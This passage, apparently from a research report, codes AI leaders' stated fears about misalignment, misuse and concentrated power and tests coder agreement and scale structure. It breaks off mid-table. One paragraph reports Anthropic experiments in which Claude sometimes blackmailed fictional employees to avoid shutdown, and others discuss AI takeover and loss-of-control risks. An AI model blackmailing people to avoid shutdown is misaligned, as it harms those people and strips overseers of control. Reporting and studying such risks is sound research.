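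Altman's accidental takeover scenario is the hardest to code. He imagines a president who can do no better than follow ChatGPT-7's advice without understanding it, and says he might one day hand OpenAI over to the model. Nobody intends harm and the AI has no aims of its own, so the two-question rule points to accident. But the scenario is close to Wang's "handover", so it should get the same code, misalignment, with accident as the rival code.

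Altman's 3 for misuse depends on this choice. He ranks attackers above an AI that resists shutdown. In October 2025 he also ranked accidental persuasion by AI above intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He doesn't seem to have compared attackers with accidental persuasion. A coder who gives a 3 only when misuse ranks above every other danger in the statement would enter 2.

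At the Federal Reserve he also predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis", because AI can imitate a customer's voice and some banks still accept voices as proof of identity. This is misuse too, but his host had asked about fraud and he was speaking to bankers, so the coder shouldn't count it as a sign of what worries him most.

#### What he now says about concentrated power

Altman's warnings about concentrated power became more frequent in 2026. At a summit in India in February, he said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them (Sharma, 2026, *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*). The score of 2 is for his accompanying argument against concentrated control, which he presented as a question about democracy, and not for the forecast. In an August podcast, he worried that a handful of companies or people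 would control AI and nobody else would have a say (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). This comes close to the codebook's definition of lasting control.

Altman's fullest statement is *Built for broad benefit* (2026), an essay he wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman and Pachocki say that concentrated power makes societies fragile and that a small number of institutions must not control most of AI's capability. They also call full automation "dangerous" and want an international body able to slow AI development when safety work falls behind. Both fears get a 2. A coder could argue for a 3 for power concentration because avoiding it is part of the company's "first commitment", but a commitment states a goal, and *Built for broad benefit* doesn't say which danger is worst.

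Altman's essay doesn't mention attackers or weapons, so its misuse code is blank rather than 0. He had signed a letter to Congress about bioweapons four days earlier, so a 0 would make it look as if he had changed his mind within a week.

It is less clear which companies Altman fears. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) presents a choice between power held by a few and power shared widely. The Decoder points out that he leaves out a third possibility, many competing AI providers, so OpenAI could be the main supplier to everyone and still describe the result as decentralised. The June essay partly answers this by calling for open ecosystems and a world where many companies and countries can build AI. But Altman's main remedy is access to AI, which his company sells, so the entry for company gain is "yes".

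The coder should keep OpenAI's documents separate from Altman's own statements. In OpenAI (2026), a policy agenda without his name on it, the company promises to resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few". The 13-page paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" is harder to attribute, because The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) calls it Altman's blueprint. It proposes a four-day week, direct payments to citizens and playbooks for containing rogue AI. The coder enters job loss and misalignment for OpenAI, not for Altman. Altman played the paper down in Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, saying that "agenda" was too strong a word for a set of ideas.

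The paper is also older than the date on its web page suggests. OpenAI's page announcing it, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), is dated 9 June because the company updated the page then. Goldman (2026) reported the paper's release on 6 April, along with critics' complaint that it was a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

### Amodei on machines, terrorists and states

One sentence in Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* could easily be miscoded. He writes that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about", but this is in his chapter on destruction, where he is comparing biology with cyberattacks and with chemical and nuclear weapons. He opens the next chapter by saying that people should worry about AI used to seize power, "likely substantially more so" than about lone attackers and small groups.

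The essay therefore gets a 3 for power concentration and a 2 for misuse. "Likely" is a hedge, but a firmer one than the "potentially" that helped keep Zuckerberg's 2024 ranking at a 2. The best argument for giving power concentration a 2 is that Amodei never directly compares seizures of power with misaligned AI.

Amodei fears bioweapons because AI could give a disturbed loner the abilities of an expert virologist by guiding him through the process step by step. Until now, few people have had both the skill to release a plague and the wish to do it, since those with the training tend to have stable careers and a lot to lose. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas. Amodei takes seriously the objection that most violent people lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but considers this flimsy protection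 because one exception is enough.

Amodei rejects the claims that powerful AI will inevitably turn on people and that theory shows it probably will. He still calls misalignment a real risk, and cites his company's experiments, in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. This supports a 2. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that by writing "autonomy" instead of "AI takeover" Amodei makes the warning easier to ignore for readers who would rather not listen. A coder who agreed might enter a 1, but the coder should score the whole passage rather than its label, and the same chapter discusses AI systems exterminating humanity.

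#### State power and company power

Amodei admits that it is awkward for him, as the head of an AI company, to name AI companies among those who might seize power. He lists four possible actors in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. Companies come last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would need to do to seize power is illegal. This essay is coded 3 for rival state, 2 for own government and 2 for company.

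His language about companies was milder a month later. On an Indian investor's podcast, quoted in Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had concentrated in a few AI firms, almost by accident. This gets a 1 for company, with 2 as the alternative because he said he had raised the worry before.

By June Amodei was treating states and companies more equally. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and compares today's labs to the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state. But his remedies are uneven. To restrain governments, he proposes banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, closing a loophole that lets agencies buy people's data in bulk, and giving people access to AI as good as the state's when it takes action against them.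 To restrain companies, he calls for tests, audits and a government power to block dangerous models. These would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not a company's attempt to gain political power. To address that risk, he mostly recommends better corporate governance, with Anthropic's own trust as an example.

In the June essay, rival state, own government and company all get a 2, as do misuse and misalignment, even though the remedy for companies is weaker. The 3 from January stays in the file with its date, because he didn't repeat the ranking. He says cyber risks are here, biological risks may soon follow, and serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". As with Hassabis, this is the order in which he expects the risks to arrive, not a ranking of their severity.

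The entry for company gain is mixed because export controls on chips for China would hold back Anthropic's competitors, but limits on domestic surveillance would restrict what the company could sell to the US government.

### Musk in court and afterwards

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit mission. On 28 April 2026 he testified in Oakland that AI "could kill us all", and gave the jury *The Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one (Roytburg, 2026). CNN reports that he also told the court he had "extreme concerns over AI".

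Musk's phrase "could kill us all" doesn't identify a cause, but he also refers to *The Terminator*, in which a military computer system turns on the people who built it. Together the remarks support a 2 for misalignment. The strongest alternative is a 3, based on "extreme", but that word expresses strong feeling without ranking the risks. The coder should leave the emphasis field blank because, as SecurityWeek reports, the judge had told lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, and Musk might have said much more about them in another setting.

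His stated concern has fallen over time. In 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared building it to summoning a demon. Those remarks get a 3. His October 2024 remark about an existential threat supported an unassigned 2, and his July 2026 interview with The Economist gets a 1. The drop between his April testimony and the July interview may also reflect the setting. In court it helped him to show that he had founded OpenAI out of fear for humanity, while in July he was speaking soon after SpaceX's stock-market listing.

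#### What the case record shows about control

The best evidence that Musk feared one firm controlling AI is a 2016 email to OpenAI's other founders, which the lawsuit made public. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that its victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. The email gets a 2 for power concentration, with a company as the holder of power. A coder could argue that it was a recruiting pitch, since it also urged OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

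A 2017 email from Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, gets no score because it is a secondhand account of Musk's fear. Sutskever wrote that Musk was afraid Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship" and that the founders should therefore not build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Hassabis, whose lab alarmed both men, did not mention concentrated power in his July 2026 essay.

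The trial added evidence about Musk's conduct. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026) reports that Musk wanted control of OpenAI's for-profit arm and the other founders refused. Altman testified that they thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence. Hairsine (2026) covers the same testimony in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) also mentions Musk's unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI in 2025.

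Evidence that Musk wanted control for himself doesn't lower his score for power concentration, because he could still fear others having it. It doesn't raise the score either. His current entry is blank because his complaint that OpenAI has become a closed subsidiary of Microsoft is about a broken promise, not lasting control over society. His 2016 score appears beside the blank with its year.

Altman's testimony counts as his own statement and is dated to the hearing, 12 May 2026. He was defending himself against a $130 billion claim, and describing Musk as the one who sought control helped his case. The coder notes this but scores the words as usual.

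### The June letter on bioweapons

In July 2026, Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* reported that almost every AI leader its journalists asked in private named a killer pathogen as their top worry. As support, it cited an open letter that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Wang and Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman had signed the month before, and described the letter as a warning about AI-derived bioweapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) similarly presents the signatories as chief executives seeking protection from a threat their technology has helped to create.

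The letter itself is more cautious. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise it, published the full text on 4 June in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories want Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, check orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers and keep records. They write that AI systems now outperform expert virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. But they call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", and say that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". They fear a "real possibility" that AI will weaken the knowledge barrier that has kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons.

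A signature gets a 2 for misuse because the letter calls the need urgent and the possible harm outsized. A 1 is defensible, since people with very different views signed the same words, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of AI hype. The coder should mark the score "signed" so that readers can distinguish it from scores based on a leader's own words. The letter doesn't discuss loss of control or concentrated power. Musk isn't among its listed signatories, but he may not have been asked, so his misuse score stays blank.

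The private interviews Axios reports get no scores because Axios gives neither names nor dates. In support of its account, Axios also cites a survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities at 12%, even with precautions. The dangerous capabilities category mixes misuse with misalignment, so the figure isn't good evidence that experts fear pathogens most.

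The leaders' other remarks in 2026 are consistent with the letter. Hassabis put biological threats 18 months away, and Amodei wrote in June that they might soon follow the cyber risks. According to an Axios comparison that includes Altman's article in the Financial Times, all three heads of leading labs cited bioweapons and cyberattacks in their summer proposals for regulation.

### Do leaders stress bioweapons over loss of control?

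Altman is the only one of the four who has said publicly, in July 2025, that misuse worries him more than loss of control. In his 2026 essays he discusses control and concentrated power more than weapons. Hassabis and Amodei expect biological threats sooner than loss of control, but neither ranks them as worse. Amodei, who has written the most about bioweapons, ranks the seizure of power above them. Musk talks about killer machines but not pathogens. Wang signed the June letter, but his own warning in November was about losing control.

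The claim therefore holds for Altman in 2025, but it holds for Hassabis and Amodei only if "over" means "sooner than". Axios could still be right about what leaders say in private, but then their public statements would understate their fear of pathogens, which seems odd given how openly they discuss pathogens.

Altman's statements suggest that the emphasis on bioweapons may reflect an audience in Washington. He ranked misuse first in front of American financial regulators, and signed a letter on bioweapons addressed to Congress. In India, on a podcast and in an essay for OpenAI's general readers, he talked about concentrated power. He signed the letter on June 4, 2026, and published the essay, which doesn't mention weapons, four days later.

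This evidence is fairly weak. A letter about DNA orders could hardly be about anything but biology, and at the Federal Reserve Altman was answering an open question. The setting may have prompted him to mention the power grid and the financial system, but it doesn't explain why he ranked loss of control lower. The Washington argument also has counterexamples. OpenAI's April paper was aimed at lawmakers and included playbooks for rogue AI, and Amodei's June essay, also about American policy, put loss of control on the same list of mandatory tests as biological weapons. Amodei had already supported compulsory DNA screening in his January essay, written for a much wider public, where he cited a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

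A better explanation may be that politicians can require DNA screening to guard against bioweapons. Screening is cheap, and several DNA companies support it. The duty falls on those companies rather than on AI labs, so AI executives can endorse it without giving anything up. Nobody has a comparable fix for loss of control. A leader who fears both dangers equally would probably still mention pathogens more often when asking Congress to act.

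A proper test of the audience explanation would compare the same leader's answers to the same question in different settings. The venue and audience fields make that possible, but four leaders with a few statements each are too few to show whether the explanation is correct.

### The four profiles

Each score in the table comes from the leader's latest statement on that risk. The table then lists any different score from the past two years and the strongest rival. For Altman and Amodei, the signed letter confirms the misuse score.

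| Leader | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Ranking the leader has stated | Would his company gain from his remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2 (rival: 1) | 2 (rival: unassigned) | Blank (rival: 1) | None. Misuse comes first in time | Partly. Large labs can handle certification most easily |
| Altman | 2 (rival: 1) | 2, but 3 in July 2025 (rival: 1) | 2, companies and governments (rival: 3) | Misuse above loss of control, July 2025 | Yes. OpenAI sells the wide access he recommends |
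| Amodei | 2 (rival: 1) | 2 (rival: 3, from the line on biology) | 2, but 3 in January 2026, with rival states first (rival: 3) | Seizing power above misuse for destruction, January 2026 | Mixed. Chip controls help Anthropic, surveillance limits may cost it sales |
| Musk | 1, but 2 in April 2026 (rival: 2) | Blank | Blank. Company, 2, in 2016 | None in the past two years | Yes for the lawsuit, which would weaken a competitor. Unclear for mutual inspection of models |

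## Checking that coders agree and that the fears are separate

For many of the scores in the leaders' profiles, a coder could plausibly have chosen a different one. If a second coder often did, the profiles would depend on who did the coding, so researchers compare the scores of two coders who worked separately. They also need to check whether the three fears should be scored separately. If leaders who fear one danger always fear the others too, a single score holds the same information and takes less work.

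### Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement, the share of statements on which two coders enter the same code, can be high for the wrong reason. If leaders mention a risk in one statement out of 50, two coders who enter "no" every time without reading anything will agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar who devised it, compares the coders' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

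α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. It is negative if they disagree more than chance would predict, for example because they read a rule in opposite ways. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives Krippendorff's usual thresholds. Researchers can rely on codes with an alpha of 0.80 or more, should draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80, and should not trust those below 0.667. These cut-offs are conventions, so a result of 0.79 is hardly different from one of 0.81.

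The table shows two cases. In each, two coders read ten statements, mark whether the leader voices a given risk (yes or no), and disagree on two.

| | Risk that comes up often | Risk that rarely comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 3 statements | 0 statements |
| Both coders say no | 5 statements | 8 statements |
| Coders disagree | 2 statements | 2 statements |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
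| "Yes" codes out of 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.505 | 0.189 |
| Alpha | 0.60 | −0.06 |

The expected disagreement is the chance that two codes drawn at random from all 20 differ. With 8 "yes" codes and 12 "no" codes, that chance is 2 × (8 × 12) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.505. With 2 "yes" codes and 18 "no" codes, it is only 0.189. The coders disagreed on 20% of statements in both cases, which is much better than chance in the first and slightly worse than chance in the second.

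Neither result reaches 0.667. The second is low even though the coders agreed on eight statements out of ten, because in all eight neither coder saw the risk. They never agreed that a statement contained it, so their agreement is no evidence that they can recognise the risk when it comes up.

The low alpha is also unstable. If both coders had said yes to one of those eight statements, alpha would have risen from −0.06 to 0.41. Marzi and colleagues' online calculator helps show this uncertainty. It draws statements at random from the sample, with repeats, recalculates alpha for each new set, and reports the range that contains most of the results. A coder who publishes alpha should publish that range too.

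### Testing rare risks and concern levels

Each risk needs its own alpha, because a pooled figure can hide low reliability on one of them. Suppose two coders read 50 statements and disagree on two of them for each of the three risks. Misalignment and misuse each get 40 "yes" codes out of 100, while power concentration gets only two, both from the statements on which the coders disagree. Alpha is 0.92 for misalignment and for misuse, but −0.01 for power concentration. If the coders pool all 300 codes, they get 0.90 and might report that their whole codebook is reliable. Krippendorff describes alpha as a test of one variable at a time, and here each risk is a variable.

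A rare risk also needs a larger sample. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, in the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, recommends enough material for each code to produce at least five agreements by chance. If 40% of codes are "yes", two coders guessing at that rate would both say yes to 16% of statements, so about 32 statements are enough. If 10% are "yes", they need 500. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI, compared with 11% for malicious use. At 3%, coders would need more than 5,500 statements.

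Nobody will find 5,500 interviews with AI executives, so the practical approach is to search for likely words, such as "monopoly" or "in the hands of", and mix the statements this finds with others drawn at random. The rare risk then comes up often in the test sample, which shows whether the coders can apply the rule. Agreement on this sample will usually be higher than on an ordinary set of statements, so the coder should say how they chose it.

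Concern levels need a version of alpha that counts a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3. The version for ranks suits the 0–3 scale because its steps may not be equal. For one set of codes from four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 if the numbers are only labels, 0.82 if they are ranks and 0.85 if they are equally spaced quantities. Only the last two pass 0.80, so researchers should choose the version before they see the results.

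Alpha allows for missing scores, but it ignores any statement that only one coder scored, so blanks can hide disagreements. One coder could score LeCun's 2023 post on regulation a 3 for power concentration, while another reads it as only a worry about market share and leaves it blank. Alpha would ignore this disagreement, even though it is as large as two coders can have. Coders should therefore test agreement twice, once on whether each statement expresses a risk at all, and once on the level, using only the statements both coders scored.

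### Repairing a codebook that fails

Marzi and colleagues note that a low alpha can be caused by the coders or by the rules. Coders can usually tell which by rereading the statements.

1. List every statement on which the coders disagreed, and ask each coder which words decided their score.
2. Count which codes they confused. If most disagreements are between misuse and power concentration, the boundary between them is unclear. If the disagreements are scattered, the coders probably need more practice.
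3. Rewrite the rule, and add the disputed statement to the codebook as an example.
4. Test the new rule on statements that nobody has coded yet, preferably with a coder who did not help to write it.

Coders could file Mensch's warning about companies' influence under either power concentration or misuse. To settle his case, a rewritten codebook could count influence as lasting if the speaker describes a general change in how people get their information, but not if he describes a campaign to win one vote. A speaker who worries about "constant propaganda" could still fit either category, so the new rule needs an example of each.

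Coders should report how well they agreed before discussing their disagreements, because agreement reached through discussion doesn't show whether a new coder using the same codebook would assign the same scores. Merging misuse with power concentration would almost certainly raise alpha, but it is better to keep the codes separate and report that one of them is unreliable.

Alpha can be high even when the codes are wrong, because two coders trained by the same person may make the same mistake every time. A high alpha shows that others can repeat the work, but not that the codes capture what leaders fear.

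### Whether the three fears fit one scale

A single score for worry makes most sense if the fears are cumulative, meaning that anyone who voices a rarer fear also voices the more common ones. Social scientists call this a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. School arithmetic works roughly this way. Pupils who can do long division can nearly always add, so one mark shows which sums a pupil can do. If AI fears formed a Guttman scale, all executives who voiced exactly two fears would have voiced the same two.

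A leader either voices or doesn't voice each of the three risks, so there are eight possible patterns. The table assumes that misalignment is the most common fear and power concentration the rarest. Its last column shows which patterns fit a looser kind of scale, where leaders and fears have positions on a line and leaders voice the fears nearest to them.

| Fears the leader voices | Fits a cumulative scale | Fits a nearest-fear line |
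|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment only | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse only | No | Yes |
| Power concentration only | No | Yes |
| Misalignment and misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse and power concentration | No | Yes |
| Misalignment and power concentration | No | No |
| All three | Yes | Yes |

Only four patterns fit the cumulative scale, and which four depends on the order of the fears. In any order, only the most common fear can occur alone, so a leader who fears only misuse and one who fears only power concentration can't both fit.

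The leaders' profiles nearly contradict a cumulative scale, on which anyone who voices the rarer fear also voices the more common one. A fear counts as voiced if it scores 2 or 3. LeCun and Mensch voice power concentration and dismiss misalignment, so power concentration would have to be the more common fear. Hassabis and Wang voice misalignment and have no score for power concentration, which would make misalignment the more common one, but they may fear concentrated power without having said so. The only leader with an explicit low score for power concentration alongside a voiced fear of misalignment is Altman, whose June 2025 essay scores 2 for misalignment and 1 for power concentration, and a stricter coder would leave that 1 blank. The cumulative scale is probably wrong, but the evidence against it depends partly on what leaders have not said.

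#### The best case for one dimension

A better argument for a single dimension is that the three fears lie on a line from misalignment through misuse to power concentration, rather than that leaders differ in how many fears they have. The line could run from fear of the machine, through fear of people who abuse it, to fear of people who own it. Each leader has a place on the line and voices the fears closest to it, much as voters support the parties closest to their own views. LeCun and Mensch would be at the power concentration end, Hassabis between misalignment and misuse, and Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, who voice all three fears, near the middle.

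Seven of the eight patterns fit this line. The exception is voicing fears of misalignment and power concentration but not misuse, which lies between them. None of the profiles clearly has that pattern, though Zuckerberg's would if a coder gave his August 2026 essay the rival score of 1 for misuse.

The nearest-fear line is easy to fit because it excludes only one of the eight possible patterns. If 12 leaders each had a pattern chosen at random, all of them would fit the line about one time in five and the cumulative scale in the table about one time in 4,000. Coders can make the test harder by splitting power concentration into three fears, by whether the power goes to a company, a rival state or the leader's own government. The resulting five fears make 32 patterns, of which 16 fit a nearest-fear line and six fit a cumulative scale.

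The line also needs a second number for each leader, for how wide a range of fears they voice. If everyone voiced the fears within the same distance of their own place, no set of leaders could include both one who voices only misuse and one who voices all three. All seven patterns can occur only if some leaders have a wider range than others. A leader's place on the line doesn't measure how worried they are. LeCun would sit at one end because of what he fears, and a leader at the other end could be just as alarmed. Even a perfect fit would not justify ranking leaders from least to most worried.

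### Field's two clusters

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), the main survey on this question, found two camps, which seems to support a single dimension of disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and the sample came to 111 experts. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

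Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the top nine into statements. The experts rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again. The passages changed their ratings little.

Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means the answers are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. In one cluster, "AI as a controllable tool", experts who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", experts who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think technical researchers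 should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These are clusters of beliefs, and individual experts don't divide so neatly. Before the reading, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, since one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The two camps could be the ends of a range, with many experts in the middle.

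None of the nine statements mentions concentrated power or people misusing AI. One of the four passages was a WIRED article about blocking malicious use of AI, but Field included it as a neutral baseline because it did not cover existential risk. The closest reference to concentrated power came from an expert whom Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. The expert replied that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", rather than evil AI destroying humanity.

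The survey is therefore evidence about how opinions on misalignment fit together, but not about whether fear of concentrated power belongs on the same scale. LeCun would land in the "tool" cluster, and his main fear would not show up. He is also an exception to Field's suggestion that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. In the survey, 63% of experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, but LeCun debated the idea with Stuart Russell and still didn't change his view.

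### Surveys that tested whether worries separate

Factor analysis is the usual way to find out whether several worries are really one. Researchers ask many people many questions, then look for a small number of underlying factors that would explain why some answers rise and fall together. If one factor explains most of the pattern, a single score loses little information, but if it takes several, an average mixes different worries.

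The strongest evidence for a single score comes from *Study Report*, Travis M.'s survey for the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 American adults rated their concern about 16 possible harms from AI. Unlike Field's statements, the list covered all three fears, with items such as scams, authoritarian control, concentration of power, ceding control to AI and superintelligence. One factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in the answers, far more than any other. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48.

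People who worry about one of these harms are therefore likely to worry about the others, but an average correlation of 0.48 means that one worry typically accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in another. Some of the overlap may come from the questionnaire. All 16 questions used the same scale, so people who tend to choose "extremely concerned" on one will probably do so on the next. Half the participants also read a long description of superintelligence that covered both one person using it to control the world and the system itself escaping control. Their answers to the superintelligence question therefore mix power concentration with misalignment.

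Uğur and Dursun (2025), of Sakarya University in Türkiye, found the opposite in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*. In 2024 they gave 1,151 adults a 63-question survey. They looked for factors in the answers of 806 people and tested the result on the other 345. This gave nine factors, with correlations between them from about 0.15 to 0.61. "Cybernetic revolt fear", which includes questions such as whether AI may one day act against human control, was separate from "technoparanoia", which covers surveillance, control and misuse of AI by people.

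That supports keeping misalignment apart from misuse and power concentration, but the technoparanoia questions don't separate those two from each other. The nine factors also partly reflect the survey's design, because Uğur and Dursun assembled it from existing scales that other researchers had written to measure different things. The paper's numbers need some caution too, because it gives 190 degrees of freedom for one preliminary test, which matches 20 questions, not 63.

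Their survey also shows that a high Cronbach's alpha doesn't prove that a set of questions measures a single fear. Researchers often report this statistic to justify adding answers together. It measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, not how well coders agree. Uğur and Dursun's whole questionnaire scored an excellent 0.93, even though they found nine factors in it and some of its questions were about confidence with technology. The AI Anxiety Scale, an older questionnaire that supplied many of their questions, scores 0.96 overall and has four factors, according to *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*. The factors are learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, not understanding how it works, and its malfunctions. Power concentration isn't among them because factor analysis can only find worries that the researchers asked about.

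Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, used a simpler method on a list closer to the three fears. In October 2023, about 120 AI researchers and 400 American voters rated how likely and how damaging each of 18 risks would be. The team looked for groups of risks whose ratings correlated above 0.5. Ratings of damage from terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons correlated with those for terrorist AI weapons (0.66 for researchers, 0.71 for voters) and cyberattacks (0.63 and 0.60). Ratings for AI taking over governments correlated with those for the collapse of civilisation (0.81 and 0.74) and human extinction (0.73 and 0.66). Misuse and loss of control thus formed two groups in both samples.

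Power concentration split by who would hold the power. Both samples grouped the damage from an authoritarian state gaining a lead in AI with the damage from a war between great powers. The survey had a separate question on a few companies gaining extreme influence, and voters grouped the likelihood of that with social and economic risks. This is a good reason to record companies and states separately in the codebook. The evidence is rough, though, because the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary and only 120 of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed agreed to take part.

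Another approach sorts people instead of questions. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar answers, to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults. They found four types, from "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) to "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%). The types look largely like levels on a single scale, since people more concerned about AI also rated road dangers as worse. But views on whether AI drives better than humans depended more on trust than on concern. The nine questions used to define the types were about everyday uses of AI, so the study provides little evidence about fears of takeover or concentrated power.

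Group totals can't show whether the same people hold both fears. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 73% of 1,345 AI researchers thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. Anywhere from 46% to 73% of the researchers could hold both views. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their top three concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose power centralization, but these percentages don't show how many chose both.

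### What a dozen leaders can show

A researcher with a dozen leaders' profiles can't run a useful factor analysis on them, because correlations from so few people are too uncertain. If two fears correlated at 0.5 among twelve leaders, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.83. For 403 people and a correlation of 0.48, the range is 0.40 to 0.55.

Coding more leaders would not fix the problem of having only three scores for each. Three risks give three correlations, and a one-factor model has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually match the correlations exactly whether or not it is true. Uğur and Dursun had at least three questions for each of their factors. A coder would need something similar, such as separate scores for bioweapons, cyberattacks and fraud under misuse.

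Blank scores reduce the data further. Of the leaders profiled so far, only Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei have current scores for all three risks. All three score 2 for misalignment and 2 for misuse, and a correlation can't be calculated for scores that don't vary. Leaders also influence each other's scores. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Wang signed the same letter on bioweapons, so their scores are not four independent observations.

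A few clear counterexamples can't refute the finding that worried people tend to worry about everything, because a correlation of 0.48 leaves room for many exceptions. But they can show that a single label is wrong for an individual leader. In one interview, Mensch dismissed extreme risks and called companies' influence over thought the real danger, so labeling him either worried or unworried would misdescribe one of his views.

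Both scores in a counterexample should come from explicit words, ideally in one statement, and be at least two levels apart. Two coders should have reached them independently. The contrast should also hold if a coder chooses the rival codes. Mensch's does, because the rival to his power concentration code is a 3 for misuse, which still contrasts with his 1 for misalignment. A sceptic would have to choose the rival code for several statements over three years to remove LeCun's contrast.

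No profile shows the reverse pattern as clearly, with a high score for misalignment and an explicit 0 for power concentration. Coders who want to test the scales further should look for a leader with those scores, because ten more leaders who voice all three fears would fit every scale described here.

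## Comparing labs without misranking them

Index-makers and journalists usually want to compare companies, not individual executives. Ranking companies on a measure that merges the three fears can put them in the wrong order even when every underlying code is right. One published index has an indicator that comes close to measuring stated fear, and its design shows how this can happen.

### The extreme-risk indicator in the AI Safety Index

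For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven experts on AI safety and governance graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published the edition in July.

One of the 37 indicators, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers what companies and their leaders say in public. It measures how far they recognise that AI could do catastrophic harm, and how actively they warn others about it with evidence and analysis. The criteria are how often, how specifically and how prominently they discuss catastrophic outcomes, which include existential risks, mass casualties and "societal-scale disruption". The evidence includes blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not technical papers or formal safety frameworks, because other indicators cover them.

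These criteria measure how much leaders emphasize a risk more than how much it concerns them. A leader who called loss of control the chief danger only once, in an obscure interview, would score low on frequency and prominence. The institute doesn't claim to measure worry, so this is a problem only if readers treat the indicator as a ranking of who is most afraid.

The institute publishes no ranking on this indicator alone. Its reviewers read notes on each company and grade whole domains. This indicator is one of ten in the Information Sharing domain, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each one. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall grade. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of a company's overall grade, and moving from an F to an A on it would add about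 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

The table summarises the notes on four of the companies, with the grades they received.

| Company | How the institute describes its communication | What its notes include on concentrated power | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
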